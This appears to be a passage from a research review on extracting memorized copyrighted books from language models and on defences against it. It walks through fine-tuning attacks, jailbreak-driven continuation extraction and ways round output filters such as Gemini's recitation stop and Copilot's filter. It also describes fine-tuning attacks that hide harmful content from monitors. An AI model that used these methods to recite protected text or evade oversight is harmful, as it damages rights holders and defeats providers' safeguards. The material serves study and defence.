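Liu and colleagues also investigated how the books got into the models' training data. They searched two web corpora, totaling 8 trillion tokens, for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only 13% had no match, so most of the long passages were on the open web in slightly different form. This weakens but does not refute the inference that the companies trained on complete pirated copies. Eighty of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known pirate collections, but popular books would be there whether or not the companies had used those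 collections.

### How much of a book counts as covered

The number that made the study widely known is the share of a book that the models can reproduce, up to 85 or 90%. Liu and colleagues call it book memorization coverage, or bmc@5, and define it as

bmc@5 = (words of the book that lie in a counted match) ÷ (all words of the book).

To find the counted matches, their program searches each output for runs of at least five consecutive words that also occur anywhere in the book. Summaries sometimes repeat phrases from the book, so the program removes any stretch of five or more words that also appears in the prompt. It keeps what remains of a run if that is still at least five words long. It then combines the matches from all the outputs and marks the corresponding words of the book as covered.

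Take a "book" of 20 words: "The ferry left at dawn and nobody on the quay waved except the old dog that had missed the boat." The summary in the prompt reads: "A ferry departs at dawn, and the only farewell comes from an old dog that had missed the boat." The model produces three outputs:

| Output | Words shared with the book | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry left at dawn and the crew slept. | the ferry left at dawn and (6) | Counts all six |
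| Only the old dog that had missed the boat seemed to mind. | the old dog that had missed the boat (8) | Cuts the seven that are also in the summary, then drops the one that remains |
| Nobody on the quay spoke. | nobody on the quay (4) | Ignores them as too few |

Six of the 20 words are covered, so bmc@5 is 30%.

By this measure, the untuned GPT-4o covered 7.4% of the average book. The tuned models averaged 35.2% when trained on the same author and 48.5% when trained on Murakami. The higher figure doesn't mean that training on Murakami works better than training on an author's own books, because the two groups contain different test books and the second has many bestsellers, such as *Twilight*. Across the whole set, coverage rose with a book's number of ratings on the readers' website Goodreads (the rank correlation was 0.70). The highest score was 91.9%, for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

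The same procedure can also combine matches from many outputs into longer blocks, using a program that has the book. GPT-4o's longest block for *The Hunger Games*, assembled this way, has 3,761 words, eight times the longest run in any one output. Block length therefore doesn't measure how much text the model recited at once.

### The objection to five-word matches

In September 2026 a specialist in extraction published a detailed critique of an earlier version of the paper. Plaintiffs in copyright cases had been asking the specialist whether they could rely on the paper, so the meaning of the coverage figure mattered outside the field.

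The critic objected mainly that the matches were too short. Five words are about seven tokens, and English has many phrases of that length that any competent writer might produce. Cooper and colleagues had found that prediction alone could account for about a quarter of OLMo 2 32B's apparent extractions at 10 tokens, when the model had one attempt at each passage. Liu and colleagues gave their models 100 attempts and accepted a match with any part of the book. In their data, the critic found 24 combinations of book and model with coverage between 20% and 51% but no matching run longer than 20 words. In one of these, GPT-4o covered 43% of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, but its longest run was 17 words.

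Many short matches can add up to useful evidence, but only if someone has measured how large the total would be for a book the model was not trained on.

The critic next objected to the summaries, which contain the names, the events and their order. The program removes only stretches of five or more words that the prompt and the output share. In the ferry example, the prompt supplied "ferry" and "at dawn and", so a fluent model that had never seen the book would need only "the" and "left" to score 30%. The critic pointed out that the released code for GPT-4o makes this more likely because it includes an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in the order given. The code for the other two models doesn't appear to include that instruction.

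A control using a book published after a model's training data ended could have measured both effects. The researchers would write summaries of the book and run the entire procedure, and any coverage would be a false positive. Liu and colleagues instead kept the test book the same and changed the fine-tuning material. When they used synthetic stories, coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4% for GPT-4o, 20.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Liu and colleagues call this near-zero extraction. The critic replied that 19.4% would count as a fifth of the book in the main experiment, so it can't be treated as nothing in a control.

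The synthetic stories also complicate the paper's claim. After training on them, Gemini 2.5 Pro still produced a run of 64 words from Atwood's novel, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a run of 90. Overlap with pretraining may therefore make extraction much stronger without being necessary for it. This is worse for providers than what the paper claims, because even training material with no literary content slightly weakened these models' resistance to extraction.

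The paper also gave no costs. The critic estimated that GPT-4o alone needed 810 million tokens of output, which would cost about $11,500 with prompts included at OpenAI's discounted rate for bulk jobs, or about $140 a book. That estimate is deliberately low. The fine-tuning would have cost only about $300. In return, the researchers got fragments of each book scattered through 100 times as much text as the book contains. They needed the book both to write the summaries and to tell which fragments were genuine and where they belonged. Buying a copy is cheaper and gives the reader the whole book in order, although Liu and colleagues had suggested that such output could substitute for the works themselves.

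### What the revised paper adds

A version of 6 November 2026 contains several analyses that bear on these objections. It breaks the coverage down by the length of the run that each covered word belongs to:

| Length of run | Trained on Murakami, other authors' books | Trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
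| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The breakdown confirms that the critic was right about what the headline number mostly measures. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how much text the models recited in unmistakably long runs. With Murakami as training material, it is 5.6% of 48.5%, or under 3% of a typical book. With training material by the same author as the book, it is about 0.6%. The share is much higher for a few books. In GPT-4o's outputs, runs of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and about 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

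Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage chance alone would produce. They compared each of the 30 books from the same-author tests with three unrelated books, and the average coverage was 0.9%. When they compared each book with what the tuned models had written when prompted for those unrelated books, coverage was 11.1%. The second figure is the relevant baseline, since it reflects both the volume of output and the models' new habit of writing like a novelist. It is higher than the 7.4% that untuned GPT-4o scored with the correct summaries, so the paper's multiples, which compare tuned models with untuned GPT-4o, exaggerate the effect of memorization.

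After subtracting this floor, about 24 of the 35 percentage points in the same-author tests remain unexplained, and chance is no longer a good explanation for them. The floor doesn't rule out leakage from the summaries, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the right names and events. Testing a recent book with its own summaries would settle the matter, and neither of these comparisons can replace that test.

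To test for leakage, Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between each summary and its excerpt and correlated this with the longest verbatim match that the excerpt's prompts produced. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. The result for names is the most persuasive. On average a summary contained 57% of the proper nouns in its excerpt, with wide variation, and excerpts whose summaries included more names did not yield longer matches. But the test uses only the longest match for each excerpt, so it can't show where the many runs of five to nine words came from, and those make up most of the coverage.

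Some of the long runs can hardly have come from the summaries. The critic accepted that no model could assemble a 200-word run from a summary. The models also often reproduced a passage other than the one the prompt described, and a summary of one scene doesn't supply the wording of another. Among GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from elsewhere in the book, compared with 21.1% and 14.3% for the other two models. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts.

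Liu and colleagues found that the three models covered nearly the same words of each book, and they attribute this to shared training data. However, all three models also received the same summaries, which weakens this evidence. Any phrase a summary revealed was available to every model, which could explain the agreement on short matches. Comparing only long runs would separate the two explanations.

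The remaining finding is narrower than the claim in the abstract of the November version, which still gives 85 to 90%. Fine-tuning on one author's books, or on public-domain books, makes aligned models reproduce long passages of unrelated books that they otherwise refuse to reproduce. For a minority of very popular books, these passages make up a large part of the text. For most of the 81 books, the evidence supports some memorization but doesn't establish how much. The finding still shows that alignment does not remove training text from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3.1.

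### Screening the examples

Nasr and colleagues expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to patch than the repeated-word attack, unless providers significantly changed their fine-tuning services. An obvious first step for a provider is to inspect the examples that customers upload. OpenAI and Google let the training jobs in both studies through, whatever checks they ran. This isn't surprising, because continuing a web document and turning a synopsis into a scene are ordinary writing tasks. A check for copyrighted text might have caught the Murakami novels, but it wouldn't have applied to Virginia Woolf's public-domain work.

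In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue that checking examples one at a time cannot be enough. They built fine-tuning attacks in which every training example and every later query is harmless by itself. The attacks use variations in the wording of a model's harmless answers to carry information that no single example reveals. Against OpenAI's fine-tuning API, the attacks obtained answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. They also evaded a stronger monitor that the researchers had built and that had caught other fine-tuning attacks.

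Davies and colleagues tried to elicit dangerous knowledge, not training text, so their experiments don't measure extraction. Their reasoning still applies to extraction, which is easier for an attacker. Tuning a model to give dangerous answers requires disguising the training examples, whereas the examples used to extract memorized text contain no forbidden content to disguise.

A provider would do better to check a whole fine-tuning job, or the model it produces. A set of examples in which nearly every reply continues the message resembles the one Nasr and colleagues used, but a rule against that pattern would miss the plot summaries. Testing the tuned model before the customer can use it is more promising. The provider has the original training data, which outside researchers lack, so it can prompt the model with samples of that data and compare how often it continues them verbatim before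 and after tuning. It could do the same with a list of well-known books. Such a test would miss text that nobody sampled, but it doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's intention.

Output checks can be applied however a customer has changed the weights. Liu and colleagues report that Google's recitation filter still blocked some of the tuned Gemini model's answers, which lowered several of its scores. Repeated requests are another possible sign of extraction, since few customers of a writing assistant ask for the same scene 100 times.

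Limiting who may tune a model is a cruder defense, but it works better against new attackers. OpenAI limited access to GPT-4 tuning at the time of the first study, and it is now closing its self-serve tuning service in stages. The closure stops new users from repeating either experiment through that service, including researchers who want to test newer models for the same weakness. It does not affect models that customers have already tuned.

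No provider can prevent people from using fine-tuning to get around alignment in a model with public weights. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines, where no company screens the training examples or filters the output.

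## Books drawn out by prompting, and the filters that stop some of it, 2022 to 2026

Someone who can't fine-tune a model has to extract memorized text by prompting it, which means getting past its trained refusals and any output filter. Providers have filtered output for copied text since at least 2022, when GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, let users of its AI assistant Copilot block suggestions that matched public code.

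### Filters for exact copies

The simplest output filter checks each finished answer against the protected texts and makes the model try again if it finds a match. But when a model is nearly certain to produce a memorized passage, each new try produces the same passage, and the customer gets no answer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemFree, a filter without this drawback, built to find out how much protection a perfect check for exact copies would give. Before the model writes a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

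The software makes this check for every token, so it can't search hundreds of gigabytes of text each time. Ippolito and colleagues stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally reports one that isn't there. Such an error only keeps the model from using a harmless word. For The Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only runs that recur in the data, and 40.5 gigabytes when it held them all.

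This filter blocks every ten-token run it has stored, but a passage can pass if one token in every ten is changed. A 50-token passage can therefore get through with 45 tokens copied and five changed. The model often makes these changes without being prompted to. When the filter blocks the memorized token, the model picks another likely one, such as "&" for "and" or a misspelling, and may then return to the passage.

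Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on The Pile. They prompted the models with 50 tokens of a training document and compared the next 50 with the original using BLEU, a 0-to-1 score based on shared short word sequences. MemFree lowered the similarity most for passages that recur often in the data, but the average score stayed near 0.6 for models of every size. Some outputs remained close to the original, many of them lists of numbers. This is a serious privacy gap, because changing the spacing in a phone number doesn't hide it.

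Models also produce near-copies when no filter is in place. Counting every continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75 as memorized found up to twice as many cases as searching for exact copies. The researchers chose that threshold by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many or too few cases, so the doubling is approximate.

Copilot's filter, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code, failed in the same way. Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake* when given its original first lines. When the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote out the rest of the function with French names. With undisguised prompts, small errors in capitalization or spacing sometimes let memorized text through the filter.

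These tests covered models from 2022 and don't measure how well current filters work. Any filter that looks only for exact runs of text still has this weakness. Shortening the run that triggers the filter catches more altered copies but also blocks more common phrases.

### Gemini's recitation stop

Google has since built a check for copied text into the API for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for developers, lists the reasons a model may stop writing. One, RECITATION, means the content "may be a recitation from a source". Another covers sensitive personal information, the kind of text that the repeated-word attack drew out of ChatGPT in 2023.

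A response can also carry citations, which mark where a quoted passage starts and ends and give the source's address, title, licence and publication date. Google Cloud states in its documentation that Gemini cites a web page when it quotes the page at length. Copied text can therefore lead to either a citation or a stop. The definition of the stop gives no minimum length for a match, so outsiders can't work out how much text gets through.

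Posts on Google's developer forum describe cases where the recitation stop blocked or cut off Gemini's answers. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*, a log from 18 June 2026 shows a 58,851-token request that came back empty, with recitation as the reason. In *finishReason*, Daniel describes a legal assistant, built on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, that summarizes contracts, leases and court reports its users upload. One answer to a prompt of about 255,000 tokens ended after 347 tokens with a notice that it "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas reports triggering the stop while using Gemini to translate text from Halas's own website. A reply in that thread says the stop cannot be bypassed.

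A filter that only compares output with published text can't distinguish a passage the model recalled from one it copied from the prompt. Legal documents also share much of their standard wording with documents on the web, which may be why the filter kept stopping output for Daniel's users. Such false positives limit how strict Google can make the filter, as they do for OpenAI's filter for repeated tokens.

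### A book from its first sentence

*Extracting books from production language models* tested how well such safeguards hold up against someone trying to extract a whole book. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues ran the same two-phase procedure on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

In the first phase, they gave the model part of a short opening passage, typically the first sentence or two of the book, and asked it to continue. If the answer reproduced at least 60% of the rest of that passage in one unbroken run, they moved to the second phase, in which they kept asking the model to continue until it refused, wrote something like "THE END", or reached a fixed limit on requests. The opening words were the only text from the book that the model received. They are a much smaller hint than the plot summaries that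 Liu and colleagues used, so leakage from the prompt can hardly explain long matches.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. No model got through the first phase. The control therefore directly supports the claim about the first phase, while the claim about the second rests on the length of the matches.

To measure those matches, they defined near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. Their program evens out differences in capitals and in the style of quotation marks and dashes, then finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and in the output. It cleans up these runs in two passes:

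1. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, then drops every run still shorter than 20 words.
2. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then drops everything shorter than 100 words.

In both passes, the gap must be about equally long in the book and in the output. The measure is then

nv-recall = (matching words in the remaining blocks) ÷ (all words of the book).

Suppose a model reproduces the first 130 words of a 1,000-word story with only the 61st changed, later reproduces another run of 60 words exactly, and later still produces a five-word stock phrase that is also in the story. The program joins the 60 words before the change to the 69 after it and keeps that block of 129. It drops the later run and the stock phrase, so nv-recall is 12.9%. The measure that Liu and colleagues used, bmc@5, would count all 194 matching words and give 19.4%. The dropped run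 of 60 words would count as extraction under the 50-token standard, so nv-recall undercounts, which makes it a much better basis than bmc@5 for a claim about how much of a book came out.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best run on each model gave these results:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest block | nv-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
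| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words | 4.0% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Based on the study's detailed word counts, the shares for the same book are slightly lower, at 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. Even the smallest share is about 3,200 words.

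The run on Claude cost about 50 times as much as the one on Gemini, largely because each request resends the earlier conversation to the model. Claude's 480 answers averaged about 245 tokens, so the model had to read roughly 245 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 479), or 28 million tokens, close to the 29 million that Ahmed and colleagues recorded. An apparent surcharge for long conversations raised the bill further.

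The low price for Gemini doesn't include the cost of finding settings that worked. Ahmed and colleagues spent $171.26 on all their continuation runs with this book on Gemini, 70 times the price of the single run in the table. Repeating a published attack costs much less because the working settings are already known.

### Most books came out only in part

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books that are still in copyright in the United States, and most of them were not a random choice. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, had measured how much of 200 books various open models memorized, and the new study mostly took books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Even so, 36 of the 44 combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less, counting failures in the first phase as zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet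 accounts for six of the eight exceptions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, the first *Harry Potter* book was the only one, and GPT-4.1 had none. The table shows nv-recall for the other five books on which Claude passed 10%:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
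| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

No model went above 6% on the remaining five books. For one of them, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, extraction failed in the first phase on all four models.

A low extraction figure doesn't show that a model hasn't memorized the book. In most runs, the model reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then drifted into new prose, often with the book's characters and plot. Each request builds on the text before it, so once the story has left the book, nothing in the procedure steers it back. Restarting from the first sentence of each chapter extracted more text from GPT-4.1, though it also gave the model more of the book. Fine-tuning results also suggest that prompting can miss memorized text. The tuned GPT-4o reproduced about 44% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of 50 words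 or more, whereas prompting extracted 0.1% of it from GPT-4.1. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What each safeguard achieved

Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model and mostly ran each book once. They warn against ranking the models by their results, but the runs still show how each kind of safeguard behaved under this attack.

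Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 didn't refuse the opening request for any of the books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did, so the researchers used a published jailbreak to get past their refusals. For Claude, the best result came after six attempts on half of the twelve books where the first phase worked on at least one model, and after 2,143 on *The Da Vinci Code*. GPT-4.1 usually took more attempts, reaching 9,949 for *The Hunger Games*, and the jailbreak failed on two books within the limit of 10,000. The attempts were cheap, so refusing the first request made the attack more expensive but seldom stopped it. Claude sometimes refused during the second phase as well, until the researchers changed one setting. It then wrote out nearly all of two in-copyright novels and two in the public domain.

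GPT-4.1 kept refusing after the jailbreak had worked, and in the main runs it never got past the first chapter of any book. That probably explains much of why its scores are so low. Grok 3 also refused once, at the 24th request to continue *1984*.

Even a low refusal rate can stop a long extraction if the attacker doesn't retry refused requests. Suppose a model refuses each request to continue with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. An attacker who gives up at the first refusal has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 requests, while one who resends each refused request needs only about 105 requests in all. GPT-4.1 did sometimes fulfill a request that it had earlier refused. A late refusal therefore protects much better if the provider also ends the conversation or limits the account.

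Safeguards can also differ between a company's products. In early trials, the ChatGPT website produced the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which the researchers couldn't reliably get through the API. The novel is in the public domain in the United States, so OpenAI has little reason to block it there, and the trials are weak evidence of how the website handles copyrighted books.

The recitation stop interrupted the early runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a number of requests, the API returned empty answers with a link to Google's explanation of the stop. The researchers changed their settings and the wording of their request, and the interruptions became rare enough for them to extract three quarters of the first *Harry Potter* book. Outsiders can't tell whether the changes made Gemini write slightly different text or whether the stop depends on more than the text.

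A controlled comparison in *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) suggests why partial results are common. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on five public-domain novels until it could recite them, then prompted it with passages from the novels and scored its continuations by nv-recall. Without any defence, the average was 0.263.

One of their defences works while the model generates text. It subtracts a multiple of a smaller model's logits from the main model's. The smaller model is trained on the same novels, so tokens that are likely to come next in the novels become less probable. In the earlier example, the logits for "mat", "sofa" and "roof" were 2, 1 and 0. If the smaller model gave "mat" a logit of 1 and the others 0, subtracting twice its logits would leave 0, 1 and 0, making "sofa" the most likely token.

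This defence lowered the average only to about 0.2, even when the researchers made the subtraction much stronger. The probable reason is that, to keep the text sensible, the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top one. If the model gives a memorized token a probability above about 0.91, the other tokens share less than 0.09, so they all fall below the cutoff. The memorized token is then the only choice left, however much the method subtracts from its logit, so the defence is weakest on the passages the model has memorized most strongly.

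Another defence uses a classifier that reads the model's internal state after the prompt and substitutes a refusal if it detects that the model is about to copy. It brought the average down to 0.029, but it also blocked 84% of requests to describe events in the novels, such as Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. Alshehyari and colleagues meant it to stop close paraphrases, but it would also block much ordinary discussion of a book. Both defences require the provider to know in advance which texts to protect. The experiment used one small set of novels and a model deliberately made to memorize them, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial system.

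### Why the effort needed matters in court

More than 100 lawsuits in progress allege that generative AI infringes copyright, and the ease of extraction may help decide some of them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in several such cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

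If they are right, the compliance of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 would be more awkward for Google and xAI than GPT-4.1's results would be for OpenAI, and a filter could change a company's legal position even if it leaves the weights untouched. A German court took a stricter line in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics. It held in November 2025 that memorized text inside the model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI appealed.

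### Evidence on newer models

The book study describes four models from 2025, and its procedure still worked on some of them that December. In September 2026, Cooper, one of its co-authors, still cited it as evidence that commercial models memorize large amounts of copyrighted text. Google's recitation filter was still interrupting requests to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, but that doesn't show how much of a novel a patient user could get past it.

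Providers' own release reports have used a narrower test. The reports on Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3, and the later one on Gemini 2.5, used the standard method of having the model continue 50-token snippets of training documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced much less text on this test than Google's earlier models, yet Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a *Harry Potter* novel from it. The two results are compatible because the test undercounts memorization in chat models and samples documents at random, so a given novel is unlikely to appear even among the roughly 700,000 documents that Google used. Cooper and colleagues point out that such tests estimate an average over the training data, whereas copyright protects particular works.

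Before each release, a provider could test whether its model reproduces particular books by running the two-phase procedure on a list of famous titles. Each of the main runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than a dollar, except the one on the first *Harry Potter* book.

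## Attempts to remove the memorized text itself, 2022 to 2026

A filter has to catch each leak as it happens, but a model that had never stored a passage would need no filter for it. Machine unlearning is the attempt to bring a finished model to that state. Researchers judge the result against a model retrained from scratch without the passage. To fix the cause, unlearning would have to make the model behave like the retrained one on any prompt, even after someone had fine-tuned it or stored its weights at lower precision. Retraining a commercial model for every complaint would cost far too much, so the practical options are to change how a model learns in the first place or to alter its weights afterwards.

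### Removing duplicates before training

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, rather than the ten times expected if they reproduced the data in exact proportion. The rate therefore grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so deleting nine out of ten copies should make a model generate the passage about 1,000 times less often.

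They then compared two models with 1.5 billion weights each. One had trained on C4, a 750-gigabyte collection of web pages, and the other on C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the ordinary model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the deduplicated model produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Removing duplicates improves privacy without making a model worse at predicting text.

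Deduplication helped less when the tester supplied real text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports tests in which models received the beginning of a passage and had to produce its next 50 tokens exactly. Deduplication lowered the share they reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages repeated fewer than 35 times, but it didn't help for passages repeated more than about 100 times.

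Near-copies are a likely reason. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), about a tenth of the repeated passages in The Pile have more near-copies, with up to four changed tokens, than exact copies. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from prompts, estimates that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. A passage with 10 exact copies and 20 near-copies would then have the equivalent of 26 exact copies (10 + 16), and deleting nine of the exact ones would still leave 17. Passages from a famous novel probably have many near-copies, because reviews, study guides and fan pages quote them in slightly different forms.

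Other results also suggest modest gains from deduplication. Pythia, a family of open models, includes one set trained on The Pile and another trained on a deduplicated copy. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the second set memorized only slightly less, perhaps because those models read their smaller dataset one and a half times. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that deduplication mostly didn't affect the most strongly memorized examples, although the procedure removed only about 3% of the data.

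Deduplication is the one measure here that model developers already use routinely. Most web datasets, including OpenAI's data for GPT-2, have been deduplicated at the level of whole documents. That leaves paragraphs repeated across different documents, and Kandpal and colleagues counted millions of 400-character sequences that occurred ten or more times in such datasets.

### Training with a mathematical guarantee

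Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including a given record in the training data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. The software enforces this limit by calculating how each training example would change the weights, capping the size of that change, averaging over a large batch and adding random noise. An unusual example can then shift the weights only a little, and the noise hides much of that shift.

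Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so e^ε is at most about 7.4. Suppose an attack had a one-in-a-trillion chance of extracting a certain passage from a model that had never read it. If VaultGemma had read the passage once, the chance would be at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹² + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 8.5 billion.

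That bound holds for the whole attack, however many queries it uses. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later computation can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. Fine-tuning the model on other text or compressing its weights therefore leaves the guarantee intact. None of the other methods in this section offers a comparable guarantee against an attacker who adapts.

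The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 760 words. Google's software splits long documents across several sequences and packs short ones together. It could also sample a document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record. For k identical records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), which is 55 for two copies and about 1.2 million for seven, and the allowance δ also grows. These are worst-case limits and don't predict how much will leak, but they show why Kandpal and colleagues consider deduplication necessary even with differential privacy.

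Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in the post announcing VaultGemma that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They would prefer to protect everything from one user as a single record where the data allow it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that even protection by user can let secrets leak. A secret that several people have mentioned is an obvious case.

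Google gave VaultGemma the same kind of 50-token test as its Gemini models, using about a million samples of training data. Google found no exact matches and no near-matches within 10% of the original, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some memorization. However, most randomly chosen passages occur only once in the training data, and these are the easiest for VaultGemma's training method to protect.

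Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. When prompted with 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in The Pile, VaultGemma completed 7.6% exactly and Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%. These results are consistent with VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which is weak for repeated text, but they show that it helps little there.

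It is unclear how much of the 7.6% is memorization, because Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and didn't test a model that had never seen the passages. In the 2022 tests for *Quantifying Memorization*, GPT-2 had not trained on The Pile but still completed about 6% of a different set of heavily repeated passages from it, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. Diwan and colleagues filtered out trivial passages, so guessing probably explains less of their result.

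The guarantee costs a good deal of quality. Here are VaultGemma's scores on three standard benchmarks, in percent, next to those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and a 2019 model from OpenAI:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

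Google estimates that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained this way from scratch, but it is far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots. Google released it to encourage research and does not mention using the method for Gemini in either the report or the announcement.

### Leaving some tokens out of the lesson

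*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced the goldfish loss, a change to training that takes much less compute. It ignores the model's error on a small share of tokens, so training never pushes the model toward the right token at those points. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested a version that skips about one token in 50. Whether it skips a token depends on the preceding 50 tokens, so it skips the same tokens in every identical copy of a passage.

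A model reciting the passage has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess may lead it away from the text. If it guessed correctly half the time, it would recite a 500-token passage with about ten gaps in roughly one of every 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). In the tests, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights that had seen a passage 128 times usually scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the output in the right order. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary ones on standard benchmarks.

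*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open Swiss models with up to 70 billion weights, pretrained with a version of the goldfish loss. To test the method, the developers inserted books into the training data, and recall stayed at about 0.18, the level expected without memorization. In smaller test models, recall of the most frequently repeated texts still rose slightly with model size.

Like deduplication, the method is weak against near-copies. Changing a word in a passage changes the tokens that precede later words, so the software may skip different tokens in each near-copy. With enough near-copies, the model could therefore learn the words skipped in each one.

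### Teaching a model to prefer its own wording

ParaPO leaves pretraining alone and adds a training step afterwards. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, gave a model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and checked how closely it reproduced the next 32. They kept the 16,000 passages it reproduced best and had a larger model rewrite each one in different words. For each original x and paraphrase y, training then minimizes

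−ln σ(β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β · ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]).

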